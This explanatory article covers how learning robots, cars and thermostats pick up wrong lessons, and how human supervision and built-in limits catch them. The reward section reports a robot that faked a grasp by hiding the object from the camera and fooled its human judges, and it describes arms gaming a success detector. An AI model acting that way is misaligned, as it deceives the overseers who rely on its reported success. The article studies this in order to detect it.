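# Catching wrong behaviour in machines that learn and act in the physical world: human checking and limits on learning

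## What a physical learning system is and how it can learn the wrong thing

A physical learning system is a machine that acts on the world through motors, valves or other actuators and whose behaviour comes at least partly from data or experience. Examples include factory robots, self-driving cars, delivery robots, drones and some heating and process controllers. Engineers also call these systems "physical AI" or "embodied AI". Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research laboratory for the safety of such machines, define physical AI as AI that acts directly in the physical world, which excludes systems that work only through a person. Learning makes these machines useful because nobody has to write a rule for every crumpled bag or badly parked van. But the rule a machine learns may differ from the one its designers had in mind.

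One example is a robot arm at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany, which picks a transparent bag of accessories from a cluttered pile and tucks it into the space left in a cardboard package, low enough for the package to close. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes how Siemens adapted Pi0.5, a general-purpose robot model, to this one job. The team gathered about ten hours of data on site, in 2,535 episodes of about 14 seconds each.

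A self-driving car has a much wider job, turning sensor readings into steering and braking on roads that its developers do not control. Many cars divide this work between separate programs for perceiving and planning. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a panel at the automotive engineers' SAE World Congress, describes an industry moving instead towards single models that cover the whole path from sensing to action. Such models are harder to interpret and need more testing after development.

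The third machine is a controller that keeps tuning itself, such as one that decides when a factory's energy plant should run its converters and fill its storage. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) examines a learned controller on a real plant at a research factory. The paper concludes that letting the controller keep learning on this one testbed appears feasible, but requires methods that learn from few trials and safe ways to try new actions.

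### Policy, demonstration and reward

A machine's policy is the learned rule that turns what it senses into what it does. The arm's policy takes in camera pictures and joint positions and outputs the next stretch of movement. In a modern system the policy is a neural network, a large formula whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

One way to train the arm is by demonstration. A person guides it through the task while a computer records what the cameras saw at each moment, *o*, and how the arm moved, *a*. Training then looks for a policy π with a small average mismatch over the *N* recorded moments:

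training error = (1/*N*) × the sum of the distances between π(*o*) and *a*

The arm can also learn by trial and error. It attempts the task, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring movements more frequent. The score is called the reward, and it might be one point for every package that closes. Someone has to choose the reward, and a badly chosen one can reinforce behaviour that nobody wanted.

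Siemens worked in rounds of collecting data, cleaning it, training, evaluating, and recording extra episodes in which the arm recovers from a mistake. Repeated rounds still count as offline learning as long as the arm runs a fixed policy between them. If the arm instead adjusted its grip during a shift, after each bag it dropped, it would be learning online. The difference matters to anyone who has to vouch for the machine, because a tester can examine the exact policy that will run under offline learning, but online learning may change the policy after the test.

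### A wrong lesson, and what it is not

A wrong lesson is a learned behaviour that fits the training signal but differs from what the designers intended. Suppose the arm packs jars and crushes a glass one. The cause could be a broken part, such as a force sensor that has drifted and reads too low; a programming error, such as confusing two units of force; or an attack, in which an intruder changed the commands on their way to the gripper. The cause is a wrong lesson if every part works, the code does what its author meant, and nobody has interfered, but the policy closes the gripper hard because its training led it to do so. The remedy then lies in the data, the reward or the training, or in some limit outside the policy.

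Surveys of the field make similar distinctions. *Physical AI* (2026) separates sensing, control and timing failures from changes caused by learning, and lists deliberate attacks as a third category. *From bits to atoms* (2026) places mechanical failures and sensor faults under functional safety, the older discipline of industrial robots. It places specification gaming, in which a machine satisfies its objective as written but not as intended, under a newer heading, behavioural safety. In practice these categories overlap. An attacker can tamper with training data so that the machine learns the wrong thing, and a worn gripper can make a machine clumsy even when its learned policy is sound.

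A low training error does not rule a wrong lesson out, as an invented case with small numbers shows. A team records 1,000 demonstrations, half with glass jars, which the operator grips gently, and half with plastic jars, which the operator grips firmly. The glass jars nearly always stand on white trays and the plastic ones on grey trays. In ten recordings somebody mixed the trays up. Now compare two rules that training might produce:

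| Rule | Errors in 1,000 demonstrations | Errors in a factory where every tray is grey and half the jars are glass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grip according to the jar (the camera mistakes the material 3% of the time) | 30 (3%) | about 3% |
| Grip according to the tray | 10 (1%) | 50%: every glass jar gets the firm grip |

The wrong rule has the lower training error, so a procedure that minimises training error will favour it. The tray is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. A real network seldom learns just one rule and may mix the two, but minimising training error still pushes it towards the tray rule. Testing on held-back recordings from the same sessions will not reveal the problem, because the trays match the jars there too and the tray rule again scores about 99%.

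Data leakage is the overlap of training data and test data, which makes test scores misleadingly high. For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), Babu, Pandey and colleagues interviewed ten people who develop camera-based functions at one car maker about this problem. One engineer had pooled the pictures from several vehicles and split them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. Pictures from the same drive can then end up in both sets, so the test partly measures what the system has memorised. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues more broadly that reliability in service is fundamentally different from strong performance in training or in a controlled evaluation.

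### What changes when the learner has a body

Purely digital systems can also learn the wrong thing, and some of their actions, such as making a payment or leaking a password, are hard to reverse. But their developers can often undo an action, pause the program, test it on a faithful copy of its surroundings and withdraw a bad version within minutes. These safeguards are all weaker for a system that has a body.

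Alt and colleagues call direct contact with the environment the most dangerous property of physical AI, because it often makes the consequences irreversible. A robot cannot undo cracking a jar or, far worse, injuring a worker. They also point out that harm need not come from a collision. A robot can hand a knife to a toddler while moving gently and within its force limits. Conditions can also change between a check and the action that follows. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that correctly finds a corridor clear but sets off along it just after a person has walked in. This problem is worse when a human reviewer needs ten seconds to approve a movement, because the surroundings have more time to change.

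Pausing is not reliably safe either. A drone that cuts its motors falls. In public places, according to *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (2026), a robot's sudden stop can startle passers-by into evasive moves. Yet the opposite mistake also happens. Yang and colleagues recount how a driverless taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian: its perception software misread the situation, and its planner began to pull over instead of staying where it was. Pulling over is usually the cautious choice. So "when in doubt, stop" and "when in doubt, clear the road" both fail somewhere, and designers have to work out the safe response for the situation at hand. (The taxi case combines a misreading with a bad plan, so it is weak evidence about wrong lessons in particular.)

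A policy can crash a thousand times in a simulator without doing any damage, but the simulator is a model of the world and has errors of its own. Li and colleagues give the example of a model trained on simulated pictures in 1080p, which will fail if the real camera delivers only 800 by 600 pixels. Friction, lighting, wear and people are harder to simulate accurately than camera resolution. A good result in simulation is therefore an estimate of what the machine will do, and the size of the error is uncertain.

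Manufacturers often install one policy on many machines. If a particular mistake occurs on average once in 10,000 hours, a 1,000-hour trial of a single machine has about a 90% chance of missing it, but a fleet of 1,000 machines in constant use will produce it roughly every ten hours. If many machines encounter the same trigger at once, such as fog over a city, they can fail together. Yang and colleagues note that one defective update can also give several robots the same fault. A corrected policy, in turn, repairs every machine that receives it. But Alt and colleagues warn that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet may require physical work in many warehouses, hospitals and homes, and that a permanent network connection for this purpose brings security and privacy risks.

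### What practitioners fear

Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication for the chip industry, has interviewed engineers and researchers about such machines. The concern closest to the jar example appears in its article *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI*, where Ransalu Senanayake, an assistant professor at Arizona State University who works on robot dogs and humanoids, says that models fitted too closely to their data "will perform very badly when something new comes along". His example is a self-driving car that copes with traffic cones until somebody puts an object in the middle of one. Mike Borza of Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, worries about a robot that acts out of control or threatens the people around it. David Garrett of the chip company Synaptics recalls a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger in 2022, when the child had not yet moved his hand away.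 He draws a lesson about lockout zones, which would have protected the child regardless of what the robot had learned.

Rajesh Velegalati, a security analyst at Keysight, a maker of test equipment and design software, says the same prompt often gives him different outputs, which he considers unacceptable where safety is at stake. He wants a strong fallback and a separate mechanism to enforce rules while the machine runs. He attributes the variation to the AI still learning, but even a policy that has stopped learning can vary from run to run, because many models draw random numbers when they produce an output.

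In Semiconductor Engineering's *Limiting AI/ML Tools To Ensure Physical AI Safety, Security*, Senanayake says people should stay involved because he thinks a machine, which does not share human values, cannot decide alone which failures are tolerable. No human can try everything on a large model, so his laboratory built a tool that searches for common failures and writes a short report, which a person uses to decide which failures are bad and which are tolerable. Velegalati wants people to set the goals, define the risks and give the final sign-off. Andrew Johnson of Imagination Technologies, which designs chips, says collections of unsafe situations are generally small, so it is hard to be confident about unseen ones. Matthew Graham of Cadence, which also sells chip-design software, expects people to remain as checks and balances, with AI helping them.

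These are opinions, and some come from companies that sell tools for checking chips. None of the interviewees gives a failure rate or says how many errors human reviewers caught. Much of the second article concerns AI tools that engineers use to verify designs, which is quite different from supervising what a robot learns.

Babu and colleagues asked ten people at one company about their experience of data leakage. All six who built models or prepared data had met it at some point, in industry or in academic and personal projects. The industrial cases came to light in feasibility studies or pilot runs, well before production, and one of the warning signs was an implausibly high score. The two system designers and the two verification engineers, who check the finished function, said they had never come across a case in their work. So small a sample cannot establish a rate, but only the people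 closest to the data reported seeing the fault. Adding a human check at the end of development may therefore achieve less than its place on the chart suggests.

The SAE panel, with members from General Motors, the car-parts supplier Aptiv, a safety consultancy, a start-up and the University of Michigan, put more weight on limits. According to Li and colleagues, the panellists agreed that good model scores are not enough evidence that a machine is ready. They advised developers to define early where and under what conditions it may operate, because a system with clear limits is generally easier to validate.

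### Two responses

Human cross-checking means that a person compares what the machine has learned, or is about to do, with their own judgement of what is right. An operator may watch the arm and take over when it reaches for a glass jar too fast, and an engineer may refuse to release a policy whose test results look odd. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, as quoted in *Embodied AI* (2025), requires that "it shall be possible at all times to correct the machinery". That policy survey also raises the question of whether users, the government or a private body should monitor a highly autonomous machine. Human attention is limited, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which deals with AI agents in general, accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky and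 reversible the action is, with fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable.

Bounded learning has no single standard definition, but here it means learning under limits fixed in advance, either on what the machine can learn or on what the learned policy is allowed to do. A designer might let training adjust only the arm's grip force and not its path, or might add a safety filter, a separate program that checks each command before it reaches the motors. The Machinery Regulation, which exempts self-driving cars and aerial drones, also sets such a limit by requiring that a machine not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". Limits work at machine speed and without fatigue, but they protect only against what somebody thought to write down. If glass jars crack at 30 newtons and the firm grip is 40, a cap of 25 newtons saves the glass even though the policy still follows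 the tray, but the arm will drop some heavy plastic jars. The cap does not help if the tray rule also sends the glass jars to the wrong customer.

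## Listing what the machine could learn wrongly

Someone has to foresee that a robot arm might crush a jar before they can set a useful cap on its grip force, and an operator watching the arm does better with some idea of what wrong behaviour would look like. So the team starts by listing, for each behaviour it intends, the other behaviours that would fit the same training signal. It can begin this list before it trains anything.

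Training cannot distinguish the intended rule from a rival rule that has about the same training error or earns about the same reward. A test can distinguish them only in a situation where they act differently, so each entry on the list needs both a rival rule and such a situation. In the jar example, the rival rule is "grip according to the tray", and the situation is a glass jar on a grey tray.

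No list of rival rules can be complete, because there are endlessly many. But four sources are documented well enough for a team to search them deliberately: cues in the demonstrations, effects mistaken for causes, faulty scoring, and users who unintentionally teach a habit.

### Shortcuts in demonstrations

The tray was a shortcut inside one factory's recordings. Many arms now start from a general-purpose policy trained on the pooled recordings of many laboratories, and pooling creates other shortcuts. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million robot episodes. Its contributors mostly filmed a few tasks each, in their own rooms with their own cameras. Only 165 of the collection's 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one contributor's data. The look of the room therefore indicates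 which part of the collection a picture resembles, and so which tasks are likely. In a simulator, the team told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three went to pick up a Coke can, a task that occurs only in a different part of the data.

The paper offers a formula for how strong such a link is. Let *u* stand for what should determine the action, such as the object and the instruction, and *v* for what should not, such as the camera viewpoint. The measure is normalised mutual information, which is 0 if *v* carries no information about *u* and 1 if it settles *u* completely. For two equally weighted data sets that have no tasks and no viewpoints in common,

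link strength = 4 / (*C* + 4)

where *C* adds up the variety (the entropy, in bits) of tasks and of viewpoints within each set. If each set holds one task filmed from one viewpoint, *C* is 0 and the link is perfect. If each holds four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, *C* is 8, and the link drops to a third. Overlap between the sets weakens it further, because a viewpoint then no longer identifies the set.

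The formula assumes that tasks and viewpoints vary independently inside each set. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints in a simulated data set from two to ten, but gave every task its own viewpoint, one policy's success on unfamiliar pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero. The advice to collect more varied data is therefore incomplete, because the variation also has to be independent of the task. A link between the two can arise by accident. In recordings from a Berkeley laboratory, people moving about changed the background over time, and these changes coincided with changes of task.

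The team ran a physical test with an AgileX PIPER arm and two cameras. They recorded 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all from the left camera, and 20 with a snack bag, all from the right, with both bags on the table each time. They fine-tuned Pi0, the predecessor of the model that Siemens adapted in Erlangen, on these demonstrations. When they swapped the cameras, the arm tended to fetch the bag it had been trained to fetch from that camera's view, whatever the instruction. The team tried adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both sides. They also tried generating artificial pictures of each scene as the other camera would have seen it. Adding the third object worked better, though the figures are rough because there were only ten trials per condition.

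Two papers from 2026 try to fix the training without changing the recordings. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its test crosses the cues, so if training paired task A with cue A and task B with cue B, the test pairs A with cue B and B with cue A. The paper measures how often the robot does what the instruction asks and, separately, how often it attempts the task that was paired with the cue in training, which it calls the shortcut rate. Both measures are needed because a low shortcut rate does not prove that a robot can carry out the instruction. In one simulated test, a small model called SmolVLA had a shortcut rate of zero but completed only 10% of the crossed tasks.

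Task scrubbing, the proposed remedy, adds a small classifier during training that tries to guess the task from the camera features alone. Training adjusts the classifier to guess better and the visual part of the policy to make guessing harder. The features that identify the task keep shifting, so the instruction becomes a steadier guide to the task. The picture still contains the information, and a new classifier trained afterwards could recover the task, but the policy relies on that information less.

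In simulation, with two widely separated viewpoints, scrubbing cut Pi0's shortcut rate from 99% to zero and raised its success on crossed tasks from 0% to 48%. SmolVLA's success rose from 10% to 73%, although it had shown no shortcuts before scrubbing. With Pi0.5, scrubbing worked in two of three training runs. The third run, which differed only in its random starting point, kept a shortcut rate of about 90%, and average success on the familiar pairings fell from 66% to 45%. On a physical two-armed ALOHA robot, the task was to put a cup on the left or the right target. In training, green cups had always gone right, and purple cups had always gone left with a blue towel in the background. A variant of SmolVLA with an earlier version of the part that interprets pictures and text scored 100% on the familiar pairings and 0% on the crossed ones, so testing only the familiar pairings would have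 missed the failure. After scrubbing, it scored 97.5% on the familiar pairings and 100% on the crossed ones.

The evidence for that recovery is limited to one training run and 40 crossed trials. Zero shortcuts in 40 trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 7%, and the simulated Pi0.5 shows that another run can come out differently. The scrubbing strength also needs tuning for each model. Gerigk and colleagues tuned it using the crossed results, and they say a reliable way to tune it from familiar pairings alone has yet to be found. For now, a team has to suspect the cue before it can tune the scrubbing.

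Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, train two video encoders before they train the policy. One learns to give the same output for the same movement under different viewpoints, backgrounds, lighting and image noise. The other learns to detect those visual differences. The policy then learns to predict the first encoder's output for the next moments of the task, while a penalty discourages it from carrying information that the second encoder captures.

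They tried this on a UR5e, a common industrial arm, with 50 demonstrations per task. In training, instructions about red targets always came with the left camera view and those about blue targets with the right. When the views were swapped, an ordinary policy followed 29.7% of commands and went for the wrong target in 47.2% of runs. Their method followed 80.2% and never went for the wrong target. A simpler version without the prediction of the future did as well on this test, at 83.3%, so most of the improvement seems to come from separating task from appearance. The prediction added about five percentage points when shadows, clutter or changed lighting altered the scene.

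| Physical test | Cue in the training data | Ordinary training: obeyed / followed the cue | With the remedy: obeyed / followed the cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xing and colleagues, Pi0, third object added | Camera viewpoint | 20% / 0.6* | 75% / 0* |
| Xing and colleagues, Pi0, artificial viewpoints | Camera viewpoint | 20% / 0.6* | 55% / 0.15* |
| Gerigk and colleagues, SmolVLA | Cup colour and background | 47.5% / 27.5% | 92.5% / 0% |
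| Gerigk and colleagues, SmolVLA variant | Cup colour and background | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0% |
| Kim and colleagues, own model | Camera viewpoint | 29.7% / 47.2% | 80.2% / 0% |

*A score from 0 to 1 for the tendency to do the wrong task.

The remedies protect against the kinds of cue their designers had in mind. On LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that alters one factor at a time, the method of Kim and colleagues kept 68% to 70% success under each kind of visual change. Its success rate was 21.4% when the robot's starting state changed and 2.9% when the instruction changed. Kim and colleagues list starting positions, object layouts and the demonstrator's habits among the shortcuts their method does not address. In a simulated crossed test, extra variety in the pictures by itself lowered their ordinary policy's shortcut rate only from 73% to 69%.

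The researchers planted the cue in all the physical tests, so the results show that a planted cue can take over a policy, but not how often an accidental one does so in a factory. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify which cues the large pretrained policies exploit. A team looking for such cues in its own data can note the camera, tray, background, operator and time of day for each recording. Anything in those notes that predicts the action is a candidate, and the team can test it by pairing it with tasks other than the ones it accompanied in the recordings. The team should repeat the test when it changes the underlying model, because Gerigk and colleagues found very different shortcut rates in models trained on the same demonstrations.

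### Mistaking an effect for a cause

The tray rule is harmless as long as the trays keep matching the jars. A policy trained by imitation can also learn a rule that fails as soon as the machine starts to act, even if its surroundings have not changed. The classic example is in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). A car learns to drive from recordings that show the dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Training may then produce the rule "brake when the light is on".

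This rule is hard to detect from the recordings because it almost always matches what the driver did. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second, the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds, and the light turns on and off one picture after the pedal is pressed and released. The light rule is then wrong on two of the 600 pictures in each minute. It misses the first picture of the braking, when the light is still off, and the first picture after it, when the light is still on. That makes it right on 99.7% of pictures. A rule based on pedestrians could easily score lower, because people differ in when they start to brake.

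If a pedestrian steps out while the policy is driving, the light is off, so the policy does not brake and the light stays off. The rule got only one picture in 300 wrong, but that was the one where the human driver first pressed the brake pedal, and without that press the policy never starts braking. If something else triggered the brake, the same rule would never release it. The light and the next action are correlated in the data because both depend on what the driver did a moment earlier, but the light never influenced whether anybody braked.

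De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simulated control tasks and video games by showing the learner its previous action, for instance as a small number in the corner of the screen. Policies given this information needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score as policies without it, or never reached it, even though the extra information should have been harmless. In Pong, the policy with the number on screen had lower error on held-back demonstrations but played worse.

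They also cite another group's driving simulator experiment, which compared policies with and without a record of the car's recent path. The policy with the record was better at predicting human actions held out from training. But when it drove in the simulator, it covered little more than half the distance the other policy did and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on average), although results varied widely between runs. A team that chose between the policies by their error on recordings would have picked the one that drove worse.

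Many policies receive recent pictures or joint positions, which reveal what the machine has just been doing. A policy can then learn to repeat its last action, because in smooth human demonstrations the last action is nearly always a good guess at the next. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as widespread. A robot arm with this problem would probably hesitate before its first movement, or fail to open its grip when it should.

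No score on recordings will expose the fault. The policy has to run, so that its own actions produce what it senses next. In a sharper version of the test, a tester sets the suspected cue by hand and sees whether the action follows it. For example, the tester might switch the brake light on with the road clear, or start the arm with its fingers half closed. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) build a remedy on this idea in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*. They vary the machine's starting state, use the results to find inputs that do not influence the expert, and hide those inputs from the policy. Under stated assumptions, they prove that the method never hides an input the expert used. They demonstrated it on two simple control problems, one of which was balancing a pole on a cart.

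De Haan and colleagues search for the right inputs by experiment. If each of *n* factors may or may not be a real cause, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, which is over a billion for the 30 factors they used in Pong. They trained one network that works with any combination of factors switched off, ran it with different combinations, and estimated from the scores how much each factor helped. In the simpler tasks, a few dozen runs were enough. Some of those runs execute bad policies, which is harmless in a video game but could be dangerous with a heavy robot arm or a car. Runs on such machines belong in a simulator or behind a fence, and the usual reservations about simulators apply.

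### Scores that reward the wrong behaviour

Trial-and-error learning raises a score, so the rival rules here are all the behaviours that would score well. Some of them follow from the wording of the reward. The reward suggested earlier for the packing arm was a point for every package that closes, but an empty package closes more easily than a full one. The arm could earn its point by dropping the bag beside the box and closing the box empty, or by pressing the lid down hard enough to break what is inside. A team can find many such cases on paper by listing the laziest and roughest ways to earn each reward.

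Other flaws come from how success is judged. People often find it easier to recognise a good grasp than to define one in code, so engineers let a person judge, or train a success detector on a person's judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out this approach. Non-experts chose the better of two short clips, and the system learned a reward from many such choices. The learned reward could teach Atari games and simulated walking, although people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the learner did and the reward had to score the rest without their help.

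OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a post on the same work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people judging the clips approved, so the policy learned to fake the grasp even though no part of the system had malfunctioned. OpenAI dealt with this case by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues for the evaluators. The case is not an argument for going back to hand-written rewards, because the post also reports that human feedback sometimes did better than the ordinary programmed reward, as people gave more useful guidance than whoever had written it. The grasping case is a single anecdote, so a team cannot use it to estimate how often a physical arm would learn the same behaviour.

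An automatic detector opens the same gap, and a high measured accuracy does not close it. Take an invented detector that recognises 98% of real grasps and wrongly passes 3% of failures. An arm that tries honestly and succeeds 70% of the time gets a reported success rate of

0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.03 = 0.695

The detector is right on about 98% of these attempts. Suppose it also passes 90% of pictures in which the hand hides the object, because its training data included almost none of them. An arm that hides the object would then score 90% success without moving any parts. Once the arm discovers this by trial and error, training favours hiding over grasping. The engineer sees a rising score and can't detect the problem from the 98% figure. That figure was measured on the arm's behaviour before the arm was trained on the detector's verdicts.

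The sign of this fault is a score that rises while an independent measure stays flat or falls. The test needs a measurement that is not used in the reward, such as a second camera at a different angle, a force sensor in the fingers, or scales under the delivery tray. The highest-scoring runs are the ones to check, because runs that exploit the detector would be concentrated there. A busy team might check only the failures, which would miss these runs entirely. If the independent measure later becomes part of the reward, the team needs a new one for testing.

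### Users who teach the wrong habit

A machine that keeps learning while in use learns from people who may not know they are teaching it. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, studied an early and mild case, the first Nest thermostat, released in 2011. It built a heating and cooling schedule in about a week from the temperatures people set by hand, then kept adjusting the schedule. Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 American households during 2012, and ten households also kept a diary for three weeks.

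One man who had been content with his Nest thermostat in February was thinking of removing it by August. His pregnant daughter had come to stay and disliked the heat, so the family turned the temperature down for her, and the thermostat learned this as a daily preference. He told the interviewers, "I feel like I've lost control over it". The signal was accurate, since the family did want the house cooler, but it did not include the reason or any indication of when the setting should end. The same turn of the dial could have meant cooling the house at that hour every day or only during her visit.

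Nine participants, many with regular routines, thought the thermostat remembered their settings well enough, while eight found that it did not learn well. Those who often adjusted the temperature to suit changing circumstances had more trouble. Some found workarounds. One man erased a schedule that was "all over the map" and then limited himself to three adjustments a day, to avoid teaching it another erratic schedule. Another set the schedule by hand because he did not want the thermostat to learn from his family. These participants were supervising the learning with little idea of how it worked. The first man later deleted some temporary settings the thermostat had stored. It then stopped learning, and he assumed this was his fault.

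Eighteen of the 19 main users were men, most were technically skilled, and the device was a first version that is now long out of date, so the counts are weak evidence about other households or current thermostats. The underlying problem depends less on that product. Yang and Newman argue that more sensors would not remove it, because some of what people do is unpredictable or too rare to form a pattern. They propose exception flagging, in which the machine learns from ordinary use and the user marks the occasional input it should ignore. They acknowledge that people may not know at the time that they are making an exception.

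A thermostat's mistake usually costs comfort and energy. The same mistake in a machine with more force could injure someone. If operators slow an arm down for three afternoons while a colleague sweeps beside it, the arm may learn to go slowly at that hour and then run at full speed when the sweeping moves to another. The exposing test is to play the user. A tester gives a one-off correction, takes away its reason, and looks at what the machine does the next day, then repeats the correction to find how many times it takes to create a habit and how many to undo it. (A controller that tunes itself can also drift with no user involved, and corrections by trained operators can carry errors of their own.)

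### A worksheet for a bin-picking arm

The worksheet below applies these ideas to an imaginary robot arm that lifts metal and plastic parts out of bins and lays them on a conveyor belt. The arm learned from demonstrations, improved by trial and error, and still adjusts its speed in response to operators' corrections. All the numbers are invented. The first two rows concern shortcuts, the third a confusion of cause and effect, the fourth and fifth the reward, and the last a habit that users taught the arm.

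The people who recorded the demonstrations should help fill in the second column, because they know somebody always fetched the castings in blue bins.

| Intended lesson | Accidental cue | Possible wrong lesson | Physical harm | Exposing test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lift heavy castings slowly with the fingers, light parts quickly with suction | Castings lay in blue bins in 980 of 1,000 demonstrations | Use suction on anything in a red bin | A 4 kg casting falls from 1.2 m | 20 picks of castings from red bins and 20 of light parts from blue bins |
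| Stop when a hand is in the bin | In all 60 recordings with a hand, the worker wore yellow gloves | Stop for yellow objects | The arm strikes a bare hand | At reduced speed, 20 runs each with a dummy hand: bare, and in gloves of four colours |
| Open the fingers when the part rests on the belt | The policy receives its own previous finger command | Keep doing what the fingers were doing | The closed fingers drag the part along the belt into a guard | 30 live runs, each starting with the fingers in the wrong position for the task |
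| Lay parts on the belt undamaged | The reward counts parts that break a light beam within 10 seconds | Throw parts through the beam | A part flies towards a walkway at 3 m/s | Measure part speed and inspect for damage in the 50 highest-scoring runs |
| Hold the part firmly before lifting | The success detector uses one camera above the bin | Hide the part under the hand, or wedge it against the bin wall | The hand presses on the wall with 80 N, or the part slips out | Compare 100 runs scored as successes with a side camera and a force sensor in the fingers |
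| Slow down when a person is close | Operators pressed "slow" at 14:00 on three days while a colleague swept nearby | Slow down at 14:00 | The arm runs at full speed beside a person at 15:00 | Repeat the three presses, then place a dummy beside the arm at 15:00 the next day |

A team that cannot run all six tests would start with the glove and the sweeping, however unlikely they seem, because those are the rows in which the arm can hit a person. The casting comes next if anyone works near the bins. For the glove row, the team should also decide beforehand what result would count as a failure, because even one missed stop in 100 runs means the arm hits somebody's hand.

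## Supervising the machine while it learns

A person can use such a worksheet to watch for the listed behaviours while the arm is still learning, and step in when one appears. Stepping in prevents damage at that moment. The recording of the intervention also becomes training data, so both good and bad corrections continue to shape the policy long after the run ends.

### One takeover, step by step

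Several recent experiments start from HIL-SERL, a method for supervised trial-and-error learning that Luo, Xu, Wu and Levine published in 2025. In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) built on it to teach a Franka robot arm four assembly tasks, including pushing a memory module into a computer's mainboard.

The supervisor records 20 demonstrations. The arm then attempts the task on its own, choosing a small movement ten times a second, while the supervisor watches. If the arm is about to fail or is making no progress, the supervisor holds down a button to pause the policy. The controller resets its target to the arm's actual position so that the arm does not jump. The supervisor then moves the arm to a better position, either with a SpaceMouse (a knob that can be pushed and twisted in every direction) or by pushing the arm itself, and lets go of the button so that the policy can continue.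 Meanwhile, the computer stores the camera pictures, movements and rewards for use in later updates. Researchers call this online reinforcement learning, even when the learning ends before the system is released.

A person can push a robot arm faster than the policy is allowed to move it. Johannsmeier and Narang therefore apply the policy's speed and acceleration limits while a person guides the arm too, and record the limited movement. Trimming the recordings afterwards would pair each trimmed movement with the result of the original movement.

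A human supervisor can rescue a task that goes wrong over several seconds, but sudden impacts need an automatic limit because people react too slowly. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) observed that their operator took about two seconds to react to a mistake. Johannsmeier and Narang drove the arm onto a hard surface and had it stop once the force passed 10 newtons, checking the force every tenth of a second. The force still peaked at 22.5 newtons with their own controller and at 46.5 with the worst of the others. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) set an automatic limit by confining their arm's commanded movements to a box of safe positions during training.

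### Why the learner has to be at the controls

Recording more demonstrations would be easier than supervising, but demonstrations mostly cover the situations that a skilled person gets into. A learner's small mistakes lead it into situations that nobody demonstrated. Suppose an arm takes 200 steps to pack a jar and makes a mistake on one step in a thousand. If every step after a mistake is also wrong, the arm takes about 19 wrong steps per run on average. If it has learned to recover at once, the average is 0.2. While mistakes are rare, the average grows with the square of the run's length when the arm can't recover, but only in proportion to the length when it can.

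The standard remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. The learner runs, an expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reaches, and these pairs join the training data for the next round. Teegavarapu and colleagues credit this kind of feedback with reducing error growth from quadratic to linear.

Supervision also helps correct some wrong lessons. For example, an arm that has learned to choose its grip by the colour of the tray will squeeze the first glass jar it meets on a grey tray. The supervisor's correction then adds an example of a gentle grip on a grey tray to the training data, which originally had almost none.

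The method of correction affects how much a policy learns, as in the case of the car that brakes when its dashboard light is on. Suppose a pedestrian steps out and a human driver would brake for three seconds, or 30 pictures. Under DAgger, the policy keeps driving, so the light stays off, and the expert labels all 30 pictures "brake". All 30 contradict the light rule, but the car hits the pedestrian, so this has to be done in a simulator. If a person takes over and brakes instead, the light comes on one picture later, and only the first picture contradicts the rule. A takeover is much safer, but the policy learns less about this fault. A team that suspects the policy relies on such a cue can partly make up for this by having an expert label the pictures from just before the takeover, when the light was off and the car should already have been braking.

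### Who decides when to take over

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) summarises two extensions of DAgger that differ in who decides when the human intervenes. In HG-DAgger (2019), the supervisor watches and decides when to take control. In ThriftyDAgger (2022), the machine requests help based on novelty (how unlike the training data the situation is) and risk (how likely the policy is to fail from there), within a limit on human time.

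A machine that asks for help needs much less watching, but this works only if it can detect when it is likely to fail. The arm with the tray rule was trained on thousands of pictures of glass jars and of grey trays. A novelty measure may therefore give the two together a low score, and a risk estimate learned from the same recordings may share the policy's error. Liu and colleagues let the human decide when to step in because they wanted every task to succeed during use, and in their experiments every task did. However, this requires somebody to watch all the time, and attention fades over a long shift.

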